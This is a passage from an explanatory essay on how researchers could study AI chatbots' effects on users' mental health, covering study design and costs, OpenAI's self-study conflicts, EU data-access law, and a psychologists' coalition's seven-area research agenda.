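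Children are hard to include in these studies even when participants are paid. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with the MIT Media Lab, notes that both studies excluded anyone who reported being under 18. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), the psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one US state, and over half were using chatbots. Prinstein said that children did so "for reasons they would not share with their parents and teachers". A study that requires a parent's permission may therefore miss these children.

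Taking part may also change people, so a quarter of the panel would get no mood prompts. If everyone stayed, comparing those 500 people with the other 1,500 could detect an effect of the prompts of about 0.1 standard deviations. People may also censor what they type once they know researchers will analyze it. The company could check for this by inviting some people six months later than others and comparing the two groups' logs in the meantime.

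A large company could afford this design. The OpenAI and MIT trial paid $100 to each person who finished, or about $98,000. Paying 1,600 people the same amount would cost $160,000, and paying for 105,000 prompts at the Dutch teenagers' rate of €0.30 each would cost €31,500. Staff and software would cost more than these payments. Testing only the assistant's replies would be cheaper, but as Li and colleagues argue, a lack of unacceptable replies doesn't establish that a system is safe for sustained use.

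### Companies studying themselves

OpenAI has an interest in the result. The MIT trial's March 2025 paper has eleven authors, four of whom worked at OpenAI, and OpenAI alone controlled the logs of ordinary users. The team took steps that make bias harder. It registered its questions before the trial, an outside ethics board approved the work, and OpenAI published the instructions for its classifiers. Other researchers can run those classifiers on their own data but can't rerun the analysis of 3 million private conversations.

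Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act offers a partial remedy by allowing approved researchers to request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. They must also be studying risks to society, which under the act include serious harm to physical and mental well-being.

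The right applies to a service only once the European Commission has designated it as very large, and the act's categories, platforms and search engines, are an awkward fit for an AI assistant. It also covers only data a company already has, so researchers can't request survey answers from a company that has never asked its users how they are.

EU privacy law covers more services, because it lets people obtain their own data from any company. Karnam and colleagues used it to collect complete ChatGPT histories from 300 people. Independent researchers could recruit a panel this way, send prompts and surveys, and pay a random half to take a break, without the company's cooperation. But they would have to find the participants themselves and couldn't compare volunteers with everyone who declined.

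### A coalition's plan for shared research

Outside researchers have started to organize. In February 2026, Fairplay (2026), an American children's advocacy group, announced that it was joining the new AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, founded by Zak Stein. The coalition's other backers included Prinstein, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and the Center for Humane Technology. It invited adults to submit anonymous accounts of marked changes in someone's behavior, mood or relationships after prolonged AI use.

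Such accounts can reveal kinds of harm that nobody had thought to look for, including harm to people who have stopped using a product. Like lawsuits and news reports, they can't show how common a harm is. People helped by a chatbot would also have little reason to respond to a group with "harms" in its name.

The group later dropped that word. The AI Psychological Research Coalition announced the outcome of a meeting of psychologists and civil society leaders at Chapel Hill on October 19 and 20 in a press release, *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). Chatterjee (2026), in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, adds that lawyers and parents also attended.

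As SmarterArticles reports from the release, participants agreed on seven areas that urgently need research:

- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- cognitive functioning, including learning
- social functioning, including attachment and relationships
- emotion regulation and identity
- overreliance and dependency
- how people come by information and beliefs
- human development, especially in children and adolescents

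Most of these outcomes appear largely outside the chat. The plan also includes shared research infrastructure, a literature review that the group will keep updating, help with funding, and coordination between academics, civil society and industry. Policy and legal groups agreed to work with psychologists on ways to test the safety of AI products.

Shared infrastructure could help a lot with sample size. Ten teams with 2,000 participants each could answer the question about heavier and lighter users if they all used the same loneliness questionnaire and a similar break. But even among their combined 20,000 participants, the harm that strikes 1 in 10,000 would occur only twice a year on average.

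The coalition has its own interests. It describes its literature review as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy", and several of its partners campaign for tighter rules on technology companies. Like AI companies, it should therefore register its analyses in advance and count benefits as carefully as harms. Neither the coalition's interests nor OpenAI's involvement in the MIT trial makes the resulting research wrong.
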